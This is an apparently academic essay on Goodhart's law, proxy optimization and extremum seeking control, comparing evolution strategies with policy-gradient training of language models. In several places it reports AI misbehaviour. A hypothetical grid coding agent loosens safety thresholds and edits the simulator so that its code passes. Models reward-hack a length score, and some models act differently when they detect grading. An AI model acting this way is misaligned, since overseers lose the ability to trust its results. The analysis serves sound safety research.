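Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the system changes the relation between the proxy and the target. A planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speeds may build so many that they slow the wind. In one variant, the agent changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades. An engine controller can't use the throttle to tamper with the torque meter, but a software agent may be able to edit the tests that score it.

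The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### Proxies that leave something out

The classification explains how a proxy can fail, but not how badly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the loss can be unlimited under certain assumptions. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes share a resource constraint, so once the limit is reached, more of one means less of another. The agent's score increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent raises the score as far as the constraint allows.

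If this process settles, every attribute left out of the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it a little more, use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute, and raise the score again.

Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, the attributes within each pair stay equal, and none can go below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources to the scored pair, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their own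 simulation, and utility eventually drops below its starting value whichever two attributes they score.

The floor at zero limits the damage in this calculation, but their main theorem has no such limit. It requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if every attribute has diminishing returns and costs don't shrink to nothing. Under this condition, fully optimizing any such incomplete score eventually brings utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough.

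The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that attributes compete for the same resources and that the ignored ones can fall far. The controller at CERN also has an incomplete score, yet losses elsewhere in the ring did not rise. It adjusts only one device, and protecting the septum evidently didn't require greater losses further along. The theorem applies better to an agent that can act in many ways than to a controller with two inputs.

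Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that raising the score can raise utility. Any sufficiently small move that raises the score does so if the score covers the attributes that currently add most to utility for the resources they use, and the agent wastes nothing. Like the slope condition above, this holds only near the starting point, and they suggest that people keep revising the score as the agent works.

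### Why reward can fall at the boundary

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together fix the probabilities of the next state. A vector η records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If r_J and r_V are the lists of proxy and true rewards for each state and action, then

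J = η·r_J and V = η·r_V

Both are linear in η. The vectors that policies can produce fill a polytope (a flat-sided body), so training amounts to moving through it in the direction that raises J fastest.

In the interior, that direction is r_J itself (strictly, its projection onto the space that the body occupies), and V rises as long as r_J and r_V are less than 90° apart. When the path reaches a face of the body, it has to follow the face, and V may then fall. For example, let the body be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with r_J = (1, 0) and r_V = (1, 2), which are about 63° apart. Training starts at (0, 0.5), where V is 1. The path moves right until it meets the sloping edge at (0.5, 0.5), where V is 1.5. From there, training can raise J only by following the edge down to (1, 0), where V is 1 again.

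The path may meet many faces, and V can start falling at any turn. The gain in J per unit of distance also never increases along a path of steepest ascent, so later stretches run at wider angles to r_J. Karwowski and colleagues give this as the reason harder optimization makes a fall in V more likely. In the two-peak example, the curves themselves bend, so no boundary is involved. In both settings, V falls when the direction of travel has a negative inner product with V's gradient.

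They tested how often this happens in four families of small simulated environments, including grids and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the target, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward fell at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure includes even slight falls and depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often carefully designed proxies fail. It is still evidence against the idea that optimizing an imperfect proxy always lowers true reward eventually.

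The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designer doesn't know r_V but knows it lies within an angle θ of r_J. Training should stop once the gain in J per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of r_J, because going further would lower at least one of the possible true rewards. In the triangle, θ is 63° and sin θ is 0.89. The gain is 1 on the first stretch and 0.71 along the edge, so training stops at (0.5, 0.5), where V is 1.5. A designer who wrongly believed θ was 40°, with a sine of 0.64, would continue along the edge and lose the improvement in V.

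Given the correct θ, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments. But it also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it protects against the worst true reward in the range, and the actual one is usually less adverse. Karwowski and colleagues note that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as unrestrained training.

### Locating the breaking point

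Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no such rule can work for general-purpose AI, because nobody can predict where V will start to fall. Models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimization stops short, so training never quite achieves even the stated objective. Nor can the stated objective capture human preferences, which are vague and depend on context. V therefore has no formula, and the distribution of the error J − V is unknown. Because that distribution determines whether more optimization helps or harms, they call harm a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Without one, they expect increasingly capable agents to resist correction and people to lose control of them.

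The argument relies on theorems about tails, which describe how quickly large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats optimization as generating many candidates and selecting the fraction with the highest J. Suppose that the error is independent of V and has a tenth of V's spread, so that J and V have a correlation of 0.995. If both V and the error follow normal distributions, J stays informative until the selection is as strict as roughly one candidate in 5 × 10²¹. If V is bounded and the error follows a power law, under which very large values are much less rare, the correlation among the selected candidates can turn negative when the fraction kept is on the order of one in ten. Maier and colleagues are therefore right that a high correlation in ordinary data can't be used to predict how strict the selection can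 get before J stops being informative.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose measure underestimated how much users' tastes would drift towards what it showed them. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539.

The claim about the default is weaker. When the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, V rises at first and then sinks back to its average without any selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it returns to this level in the limit. Optimization is then wasted, but the designer ends up no worse off than before. They also prove that V grows without limit if the error is independent, its tail is light enough and V has no upper bound. (The reward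 models they examined looked light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of V.)

V can end below its starting level only if the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where V falls without limit because worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors. But dependence doesn't always lower V. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if V and e are jointly normal and V varies more than e, selecting on J raises V without limit whatever their correlation. In another of their examples, the error is largest where V is small, and selection drives V to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Tail thickness alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether V will fall, and Maier and colleagues give no specific evidence about how the errors of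 real AI systems depend on V.

### What partial knowledge can guarantee

Even if nobody can find the exact point where V turns, a designer may be able to bound the loss. At the peak of J, V + e is at least as high as it is at the peak of V. Rearranging gives

loss in V ≤ (e at J's peak) − (e at V's peak)

If the error e never exceeds c in size, V ends at most 2c below its maximum, however hard the agent optimizes. In the two-peak example, e rises from −1 to 1 between the peaks, so c is 1 and the bound is 2. The actual loss is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Capping J alone doesn't fix this, because V can still be extremely low where J is high. The losses in V need a limit too, such as the floor on attributes in the recommender example.

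Laidlaw and colleagues start from different knowledge, the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and a short calculation gives an inequality of this kind. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Let χ² be the mean squared relative change in how often each situation occurs when the agent moves from the base policy to the new one. Such a move can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so

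gain in V ≥ r·(gain in J) − √(1 − r²)·√χ²

With r = 0.8, V is guaranteed to improve if J's gain exceeds 0.75·√χ². This inequality explains how the recommender simulation could fail badly with the same correlation. Picking one version out of 100,000 makes √χ² about 316, so the guarantee would require J to rise by more than 237 standard deviations. If the agent does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

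These replies all require the designer to know the error's size, angle or correlation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a designer cannot come close to knowing enough when a very capable agent maximizes a fixed score based on outcomes. In their account, an agent acting at random does little harm because serious harm takes competence. They imagine a coding agent for an electricity grid, scored on how few outages occur and how many simulation tests its code passes. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

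Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p)·[s·log₂(s/q) + (1 − s)·log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

Here s is the lowest acceptable average reward, and q is roughly the true reward that results from maximizing an unrelated score. The chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, is p. A small p raises the requirement because the proxy has to rank many alternatives correctly in case the best ones turn out to be impossible.

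Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but that depends heavily on q. With s = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Acceptable outcomes might be that rare among all conceivable ones, but the theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Human preferences don't fit that assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second version lets knowledge carry over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive. They leave more realistic forms of generalization to later work.

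They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy that fits in those bits will, if optimized to the right degree, do better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The only further condition is that the policies tied for best without that information sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right degree of optimization, but the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues does if the designer knows θ.

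## How far a learning agent resembles an extremum seeking controller

Both cases so far treat training as following the slope of J, much as an extremum seeking loop does. A third view accepts the comparison only for some agents and some results. On this view, a conclusion from control theory applies to a training method only if the method meets the assumptions that conclusion depends on. Oliveira is close to this view in *Extremum Seeking Control*, where he calls extremum seeking a mechanism for learning through feedback but describes it and AI as partners that address complementary aspects of autonomous decision-making.

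In this comparison, the training algorithm corresponds to the controller, and the agent is part of the plant. The weights correspond to the input u, and the average reward those weights earn corresponds to J(u).

### Four estimates of a slope

Extremum seeking is one of several methods that estimate a slope from perturbations. Below, w is the full list of weights and N is the number of trials.

| Method | What it perturbs | Estimate of the slope |
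|---|---|---|
| Extremum seeking | One input, or a few at different frequencies | (2/a)·y·sin(ωt), averaged over a cycle |
| Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) | All parameters at once | [J(w + aΔ) − J(w − aΔ)] / (2aΔᵢ) for parameter i |
| Evolution strategies | All parameters at once | (1/(Nσ))·Σ Rₙ·εₙ |
| Score-function policy gradient | The agent's actions | (1/N)·Σ Rₙ·∇log π(yₙ) |

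In SPSA, which James Spall developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, each entry of Δ is +1 or −1 at random. If gⱼ is the slope of J with respect to parameter j, then for small a

[J(w + aΔ) − J(w − aΔ)] / (2aΔᵢ) ≈ gᵢ + Σ gⱼ·Δⱼ/Δᵢ, summed over all j other than i

The signs are independent, so every term in the sum is positive as often as negative and averages to zero. Each estimate needs only two measurements, however many parameters there are. The random signs serve the same purpose as the different dither frequencies in extremum seeking.

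Evolution strategies replace the coin flips with vectors ε of independent, normally distributed numbers. Each trial adds σε to the weights and records the reward R. The average of ε is zero and the average of each squared entry is one, so multiplying R by ε and averaging over trials leaves the slope, just as multiplying by a sine wave and averaging does.

The policy gradient method keeps the weights fixed during a trial and relies on the randomness in the agent's choices. If π(y) is the probability that the agent produces action y, then ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. For example, an agent with a single weight w might choose A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) and otherwise choose B, earning a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. Its average reward is p, which has slope p(1 − p) with respect to w. The derivative of log π is 1 − p for A and −p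 for B, and its average over the agent's choices is zero. Multiplying each derivative by its reward before averaging gives p·1·(1 − p) + (1 − p)·0·(−p) = p(1 − p), which is the slope of the average reward.

The last two rows of the table are versions of one formula. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) derives the evolution strategies estimate by treating the whole set of weights as the random choice. For a normal distribution centred on w, the derivative of the log-probability is ε/σ, and substituting this for ∇log π gives the third row.

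The methods still differ in how much they treat as unknown. Extremum seeking and evolution strategies need no knowledge of how the setting affects the score. The policy gradient needs the exact derivative of the agent's own action probabilities, which backpropagation computes for a neural network. It treats only the consequences of an action as unknown, and it can learn only from actions that the agent sometimes takes. *Extremum-Seeking Action Selection for Accelerating Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a hybrid method that adds a sinusoidal dither to a reinforcement learning agent's actions.

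### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies come closer to an extremum seeking loop than other ways to train a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to adjust every weight of seven models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Each round has four steps.

1. The procedure makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to each.
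2. Each copy answers the training questions, always choosing the most probable next fragment of text, so that the copies differ only in their weights.
3. The procedure subtracts the mean from the 30 scores and divides by their standard deviation, which gives standardized scores Z.
4. It changes the weights by (α/30)·Σ Zₙ·εₙ, where α sets the step size.

Subtracting the mean does the work of the high-pass filter in an extremum seeking loop, since it removes the constant part of the score.

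The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised average accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, raised it by at most 21.4 points. Evolution strategies took the smallest model from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO never got it above 0.5%, presumably because the model almost never produced a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

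Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, couldn't reproduce this advantage. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by about four points or less. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, their GRPO reached 56.4%, where Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8%, so much of the original gap probably came from how the two groups set up GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies ahead by 1.5 to 5.2 points on four tasks after 300 rounds. Together, the results suggest that the two methods reach similar scores.

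But the resulting models differ in the range of answers they give. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for models of up to 32 billion weights. Models trained with evolution strategies usually overtook those trained with reinforcement learning from about k = 2. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with GRPO on easy mathematics problems did worse than the untrained model at both k = 16 and k = 32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Policy gradients raise the probability of answers that have already scored well, which can crowd out rarer correct ones, so the kind of agent that training produces depends on the training method as well as the score.

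### Whether the perturbation affects reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also compared the methods on reward hacking, or scoring high on the proxy through behaviour that doesn't serve the target. They trained a model to answer briefly, with a reward that depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a short reference answer. For "Name one primary color" the reference was "Red", so any three characters would earn the full reward.

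GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had no penalty, or only a weak one, for departing from the original model's outputs. It did not do this with stronger penalties. Evolution strategies produced no hacks even without a penalty, and their average rewards were similar or higher.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning chooses at random at every fragment of text, so it has many chances to hit on a symbol that scores well. The second is that evolution strategies raise the average score over a neighbourhood of weights, and a hack that works only at one exact setting has a poor average.

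If the second explanation is correct, averaging over nearby weights protects only against narrow hacks. When nearby weights produce the same hack, the average is high and evolution strategies will climb towards it, just as an extremum seeking loop climbs V + e. The comparison covers only one model and one simple reward, with four runs per setting. A case from fluid mechanics shows that the risk remains. *Gradient-free learning of a closed-loop wall controller for turbulent drag reduction* (2026), which refines a flow controller with an evolution strategy, describes a solution that "scores well and controls nothing". The controller produced a wave whose length depended on the size of the simulated box rather than on the flow.

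Reward hacking can occur without any change to a model's weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a model's reward by rewriting its instructions, and the new instructions described hacking strategies in plain language. Deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour while keeping legitimate gains. The choice of perturbation may change which hacks training finds and how easily people can spot them, but each of these methods can still exploit a faulty proxy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that better exploration alone may not solve the problem.

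### Billions of weights

Sinusoidal dithering doesn't scale to a language model. Each weight would need its own frequency, and within a fixed range of frequencies, the time needed to tell them apart grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Random perturbations don't need separate frequencies, but they make the gradient estimate noisy. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolution strategies applied directly to all the weights are "ineffective and unstable" at this scale, because a random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

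The geometry is right. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that each unit of movement along the slope comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. But they also explain why the score can rise anyway. In their model, the expected gain per round is approximately

α·ρ·|g| − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)

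where |g| is the steepness of the slope, ρ is the share of the spread in scores that comes from the slope, and tr(Q) is the downward curvature added up over all directions. The second term is the cost of the irrelevant movement. It depends on curvature, and the number of weights doesn't appear, so billions of flat directions add nothing to it. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes evidence that a small number of directions dominate reward improvement in fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to matter here. Sarkar and colleagues found that they needed large populations to train a language model from scratch, and they went as high as 1,048,576.

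Dailey and colleagues named their paper after the finding that their model kept improving through long stretches of training in which every perturbed copy scored worse than the model it came from. The same can happen in the worked example J(u) = −(u − 3)². At û = 2.96, J is −0.0016. Testing 0.1 above and below gives −0.0036 and −0.0196. Both are worse, but their difference divided by the 0.2 between the test points gives the correct slope, 0.08, which shows which way to climb.

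In extremum seeking, the bias from a lopsided curve grows with the square of the dither amplitude. For evolution strategies, Sarkar and colleagues prove that the bias can grow with σ²·d, where σ is the perturbation size and d is the number of weights, so σ must shrink faster than 1/√d for the bias to vanish. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that a variant by Sarkar and colleagues that needs less computation has no such bias on quadratic objectives, however large the perturbation.

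The theorems on extremum seeking show where the input ends up, but they assume an isolated peak. A language model's score is nearly flat across a vast region of weights, so the theorems don't establish where in that region training will end up. Hoy and colleagues found that models partway between the evolution strategies solution and the GRPO solution performed about as well as either, even though the two methods had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

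Inside that region, evolution strategies wander. In directions that don't affect the score, the standardized scores are random multipliers, and the weights take a random walk whose expected squared length after T rounds is

α²·d·T/N

With the settings of Hoy and colleagues (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion, N = 30), this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO. An extremum seeking loop slows as the slope flattens near the top, but evolution strategies divide by the standard deviation, which keeps their steps almost the same length throughout, as Dailey and colleagues show.

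This matters if the target includes abilities that the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over four tasks with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions instead rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

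Ba and colleagues dispute the connection between distance and forgetting. They found that a small subset of the larger weight changes produces the gains, and that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting. The curvature term could explain how both findings are true. Random movement reduces an unmeasured ability in proportion to that ability's own curvature, which may be large for one skill and negligible for another. The score does not correct this loss.

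So the conclusion that J rises still holds with billions of weights, at least for fine-tuning. But we can no longer conclude that the system ends near a particular setting, or use any bound on V that depends on the distance between two peaks.

### A plant that may not settle, and training that ends

When a model answers fixed questions, no state carries over from one perturbed copy to the next, so the plant doesn't have to settle faster than the dither, and there is no instability from probing an unsettled plant. Steps that are too large can still cause trouble.

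The requirement applies again when an agent's past actions still affect its environment, as they did for the flow controller. The evolution strategy scored each candidate over less than two turnovers of the large eddies, which was so short that noise could determine the ranking. A longer run of 500 time units confirmed the chosen candidate's ranking. Such a check is rarely possible when an agent's actions affect people or markets for months, and training on short episodes may then optimize the early effects of an action instead of the settled ones.

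An extremum seeking controller also keeps adjusting while it operates. Most language models have fixed weights once training ends, so results about tracking a moving optimum don't apply to them. But fixing the weights lets a designer stop training before J reaches its peak. In the two-peak example, stopping when the estimate reaches 2 would keep all of V.

Some newer methods keep learning while the model is in use. In *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), slightly perturbed copies of a model each answer a question and are rewarded for matching the majority answer. The tracking results become relevant again, and so does the gap between proxy and target, because the copies are rewarded for a mistake when most of them share it.

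### An agent that can represent its grader

The equation for û doesn't describe the sensor, so the controller can exploit a faulty sensor only by moving the input step by step in the direction that raises the reading. By contrast, experiments suggest that some trained models contain information about how their graders work, and a model's behaviour can depend on that information.

Two assumptions then fail. First, the steady-state map may no longer give one output for each input, because a model with fixed weights may behave one way when it detects signs of grading and another way when it doesn't. J measured during training would then reveal little about V in use. Second, the error e = J − V may be small for all the behaviour the designer has examined but large for a strategy the model finds using information about the grader. Bounds that rely on the size of e or on a correlation under ordinary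 behaviour are then no longer justified.

Knowing about the grader can also make it easier for an agent to reach a large e. This difference weakens the case for relying on a well-tuned climber more than any other, although the proofs about J still hold.

### The dispute over control theory in alignment

Some alignment researchers want to borrow more broadly from control theory for agents that keep learning or redesign themselves, since small errors in such agents' values could compound. Perfecting the values beforehand would be like aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering it. Spacecraft correct their course on the way, and feedback generally works even with a crude model and an imperfect start.

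The proposal needs sensors, such as behavioural tests and methods for inspecting a model's internals, and actuators, such as further training. It also needs a definition of the desired state, and corrections that arrive faster than the agent changes. Pausing the agent between rounds could meet the last condition.

Opponents reply that the hard part is measurement. Engineers use control theory when they can influence a system only indirectly, whereas developers can change every weight of a network. If developers could reliably measure how far a model is from the desired state, they could follow the slope of that measurement and would have little need for control theory. Without a reliable measurement, a controller is also subject to Goodhart's law, because it is only as good as the feedback it receives.

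The reply is correct about measurement, since no tuning removes an error that depends on the input. But it gives too little weight to tuning. In the simulation by Tan, Nešić and Mareels, learning too fast made the loop unstable even with a perfect sensor. The reply also omits the difference between holding a measurement at a set value and maximizing it. In the two-peak example, a controller set to hold J at −1 and starting from zero would come to rest at u = 2, the peak of V. It would not push the proxy past the set value, but the designer would have to know that −1 was the right value, so measurement would still limit the result.

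Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that most alignment research reports observations about particular models and lacks guarantees that generalize. He proposes a ten-layer "Alignment Control Stack", running from hardware through training and behaviour to government policy, so that researchers can state where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others.

His worked example joins two of the layers. Training changes the weights w by a control u plus noise ξ, and a behavioural measure y, such as a toxicity score, depends linearly on the weights:

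w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), y(t) = c·w(t) + v(t)

where v is measurement noise and c, which is known, gives the effect of each weight on y. The aim is to keep y near a chosen value. Standard theory then supplies the best control for a cost that grows with the squared distance of the weights from a desired set w\*.

Perrier presents this as the simplest possible stand-in, but its assumptions remove most of the difficulty, because a developer who knew w\* would already know which weights to use. An extremum seeking loop needs neither c nor w\*, so it is a closer model of present training, but it cannot distinguish a good w from one that merely scores well. Perrier's more modest claim is more convincing. It is that control theory can help estimate how much control people have over a layer, even when the layer cannot be modelled exactly. Such an estimate would be useful for risk assessment,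 provided that it includes the error in the measurement as well as the noise.

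## How large the probing should be, and whether it escapes local peaks

A controller that followed the exact slope of J would stop at the first peak it reached, however low. Extremum seeking controllers follow the slope only approximately, because the dither samples J over a range of inputs. Engineers have often seen a loop with a large dither pass over a low peak and settle near a higher one. Escaping a local peak therefore depends partly on the size of the dither, but a large dither has drawbacks, and the loop can still miss the highest peak.

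### What a wide dither measures

The first derivation of the averaged system stopped the Taylor expansion early. Keeping the later terms, and scaling the result so that the slope appears whole, gives

J′(û) + (a²/8)·J‴(û) + (a⁴/192)·J⁽⁵⁾(û) + …

Near a peak, the second term produces the offset −a²·J‴/(8·J″) found earlier. Further away, the extra terms can reverse the loop's direction.

Suttner, Ebenbauer and Dashkovskiy (2026), in *Global Extremum Seeking With Double Integrators in the Presence of Local Extrema*, show that the whole series is the exact slope of a different curve, a local average of J:

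J̄(û) = (2/(πa²)) · ∫ J(û + s)·√(a² − s²) ds, for s from −a to a

The weights are greatest at û and fall to zero at a distance a on either side. Bumps much narrower than the dither mostly average out, so J̄ may have fewer peaks than J. But its highest peak may be in a different place from J's.

Wildhagen, Michalowsky and colleagues (2018) similarly concluded in *Characterizing the learning dynamics in extremum seeking* that a loop with fast, strong dithers in effect optimizes a function other than the original one. In those loops, lowering the dither frequency widens the oscillation, which smooths the function more. Raising the frequency makes the loop follow the true gradient more closely but leaves it less able to pass over local peaks.

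### A curve with two peaks

Tan, Nešić and colleagues, in *On Global Extremum Seeking In The Presence Of Local Extrema* (2009), use the steady-state map

J(u) = −u⁴ + (8/15)·u³ + (6/5)·u² + 10

The slope of J is −4u·(u − 1)·(u + 0.6), so J has a low peak of 10.187 at u = −0.6, a valley at u = 0, and a high peak of 10.733 at u = 1. (The paper prints the last coefficient as 5/6, but only 6/5 gives the peaks and outputs it reports.) The estimate starts at −1, so it must pass the low peak to reach the high one. According to Nešić's overview *Extremum Seeking Control*, a loop with a fixed dither of 0.1 gets stuck at −0.6.

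For this curve the series ends after two terms, because the fifth derivative is zero. The averaged slope is

−4û³ + 1.6û² + (2.4 − 3a²)·û + 0.4a²

The low peak survives only while this expression has three real zeros. Substituting û = w + 2/15 and dividing by −4 turns the condition for a zero into

w³ − (0.6533 − 0.75a²)·w − 0.0847 = 0

The equation w³ − pw − q = 0 has three distinct real solutions only if 4p³ > 27q². Here that means p > 0.3646, or a < 0.62. As a approaches 0.62 from below, the low peak and the valley move towards each other and merge at about −0.22. Above 0.62, only one peak remains.

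| Dither amplitude a | Low peak of the averaged curve | High peak of the averaged curve | Average output with the loop at the high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.59 | 1.00 | 10.72 |
| 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 10.51 |
| 0.7 | none | 0.78 | 10.23 |
| 1 | none | 0.50 | 10.18 |
| 3 | none | 0.15 | −14.5 |

Simulations by Suttner and colleagues agree with the table. Their loop got stuck near −0.5 with a dither of 0.4 and reached about 0.8 with a dither of 0.7. The 2009 paper gives a threshold of 0.877, which is 0.62 times the square root of two and probably reflects a missing factor of one half. The simulated escape at 0.7 is consistent with the lower threshold of 0.62.

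The last column shows why a permanently large dither is a poor remedy. A loop stuck on the low peak with a dither of 0.1 has an average output of about 10.18. One that escapes with a dither of 0.7 averages only 10.23, because the dither keeps pushing the input far to either side of the higher peak, where the output is lower. To get most of the benefit of escaping, the engineer has to reduce the dither afterwards.

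### Shrinking the dither

Tan and colleagues' scheme automatically shrinks the dither amplitude a from a chosen starting value towards zero while the loop is learning. Starting from a = 3, the loop reached the high peak. At that amplitude, the averaged slope has only one resting point, near 0.15, and the estimate goes there first. As the amplitude shrinks, this resting point moves to 0.50, 0.78 and finally 1, and the estimate follows it. By the time the low peak reappears, at a = 0.62, the estimate is well to the right of the valley.

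When they started the dither at 1.0 and kept the same decay rate, the loop ended on the low peak, even though 1.0 is above the threshold. Integrating the averaged equation shows that the estimate had only reached about −0.56 when the dither fell to 0.62. The low peak then reappeared, and the estimate converged to it. Suttner and colleagues also started their dither at 1 but reached the high peak. Their dither shrank about a hundred times more slowly relative to the learning, and their loop had momentum, which may also have helped. The dither therefore has to stay above the threshold long enough for the estimate to escape the low peak.

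The theorem of Tan and colleagues guarantees practical convergence to the highest peak from any bounded region, provided that one resting point of the averaged system satisfies three conditions:

1. It varies continuously with a and stays stable for every amplitude.
2. Above some amplitude a\*, it is the only resting point.
3. As a falls to zero, it ends at the highest peak of J.

The engineer then chooses a starting amplitude above a\*, a slow enough decay for that amplitude, slow enough learning for that decay, and finally a low enough dither frequency. The decay adds a fourth speed to the three that the basic loop needs, since the dither has to shrink more slowly than the controller learns. Tan and colleagues also advise keeping some dither, because without it small disturbances could carry the estimate far from the peak.

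The third condition can fail. Every fourth-order polynomial with a unique highest peak satisfies all three conditions, but in the paper's numerical trials only a little over 80% of sixth-order polynomials did, and about 60% of eighth-order ones. An engineer who doesn't know J can't check the conditions in advance. When two peaks are exactly equal, the loop can settle in the valley between them, which is worse than stopping at a local peak. This happened in a simulation with −u⁴ + 2u² + 10. A wide dither makes the valley the only resting point, and the estimate moves more slowly as the dither shrinks, so it never left the valley.

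The risk is greatest when the highest peak is narrow. Tan, Nešić and colleagues, in *On global extremum seeking in the presence of local extrema*, the 2006 conference version, give the example

J(u) = exp(1/(1 + 0.02u²)) + exp(1/(1 + 5(u − 15)²))

In this example, J has a broad peak at 0, where it is about 3.72, and a narrow peak at 15, where it is about 3.92. The broad peak is roughly sixteen times as wide, so averaging over a wide range flattens it much less than the narrow one. As a result, the resting point that exists for large amplitudes leads to the lower peak as the dither shrinks. If the loop starts near 0, no choice of starting amplitude, decay or learning rate takes it to 15. When the narrow peak is the lower one, as in another of the paper's examples, the same averaging helps the loop reach the higher peak.

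### Square, sine and triangle waves

The dither doesn't have to be a sine wave. In the loop that Nešić analyses in *Extremum Seeking Control*, the controller multiplies the output by the dither itself and integrates the product with gain δω. For a small dither of amplitude a, the averaged motion is

dû/dt ≈ δω·a²·P·J′(û)

where P is the power of the dither, the average of its square when its amplitude is one. Halving the amplitude cuts the speed to a quarter, as it does the offset. Raising the gain can restore the speed, but it also amplifies sensor noise.

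A square wave spends all its time at the extremes, so it has the greatest power possible for its amplitude. Convergence is twice as fast as with a sine wave and three times as fast as with a triangle wave. Nešić recommends the square wave as the first choice where speed matters and notes that engineers rarely use it. Raising ω also speeds up convergence if the plant responds instantly, but a plant with its own dynamics needs time to settle.

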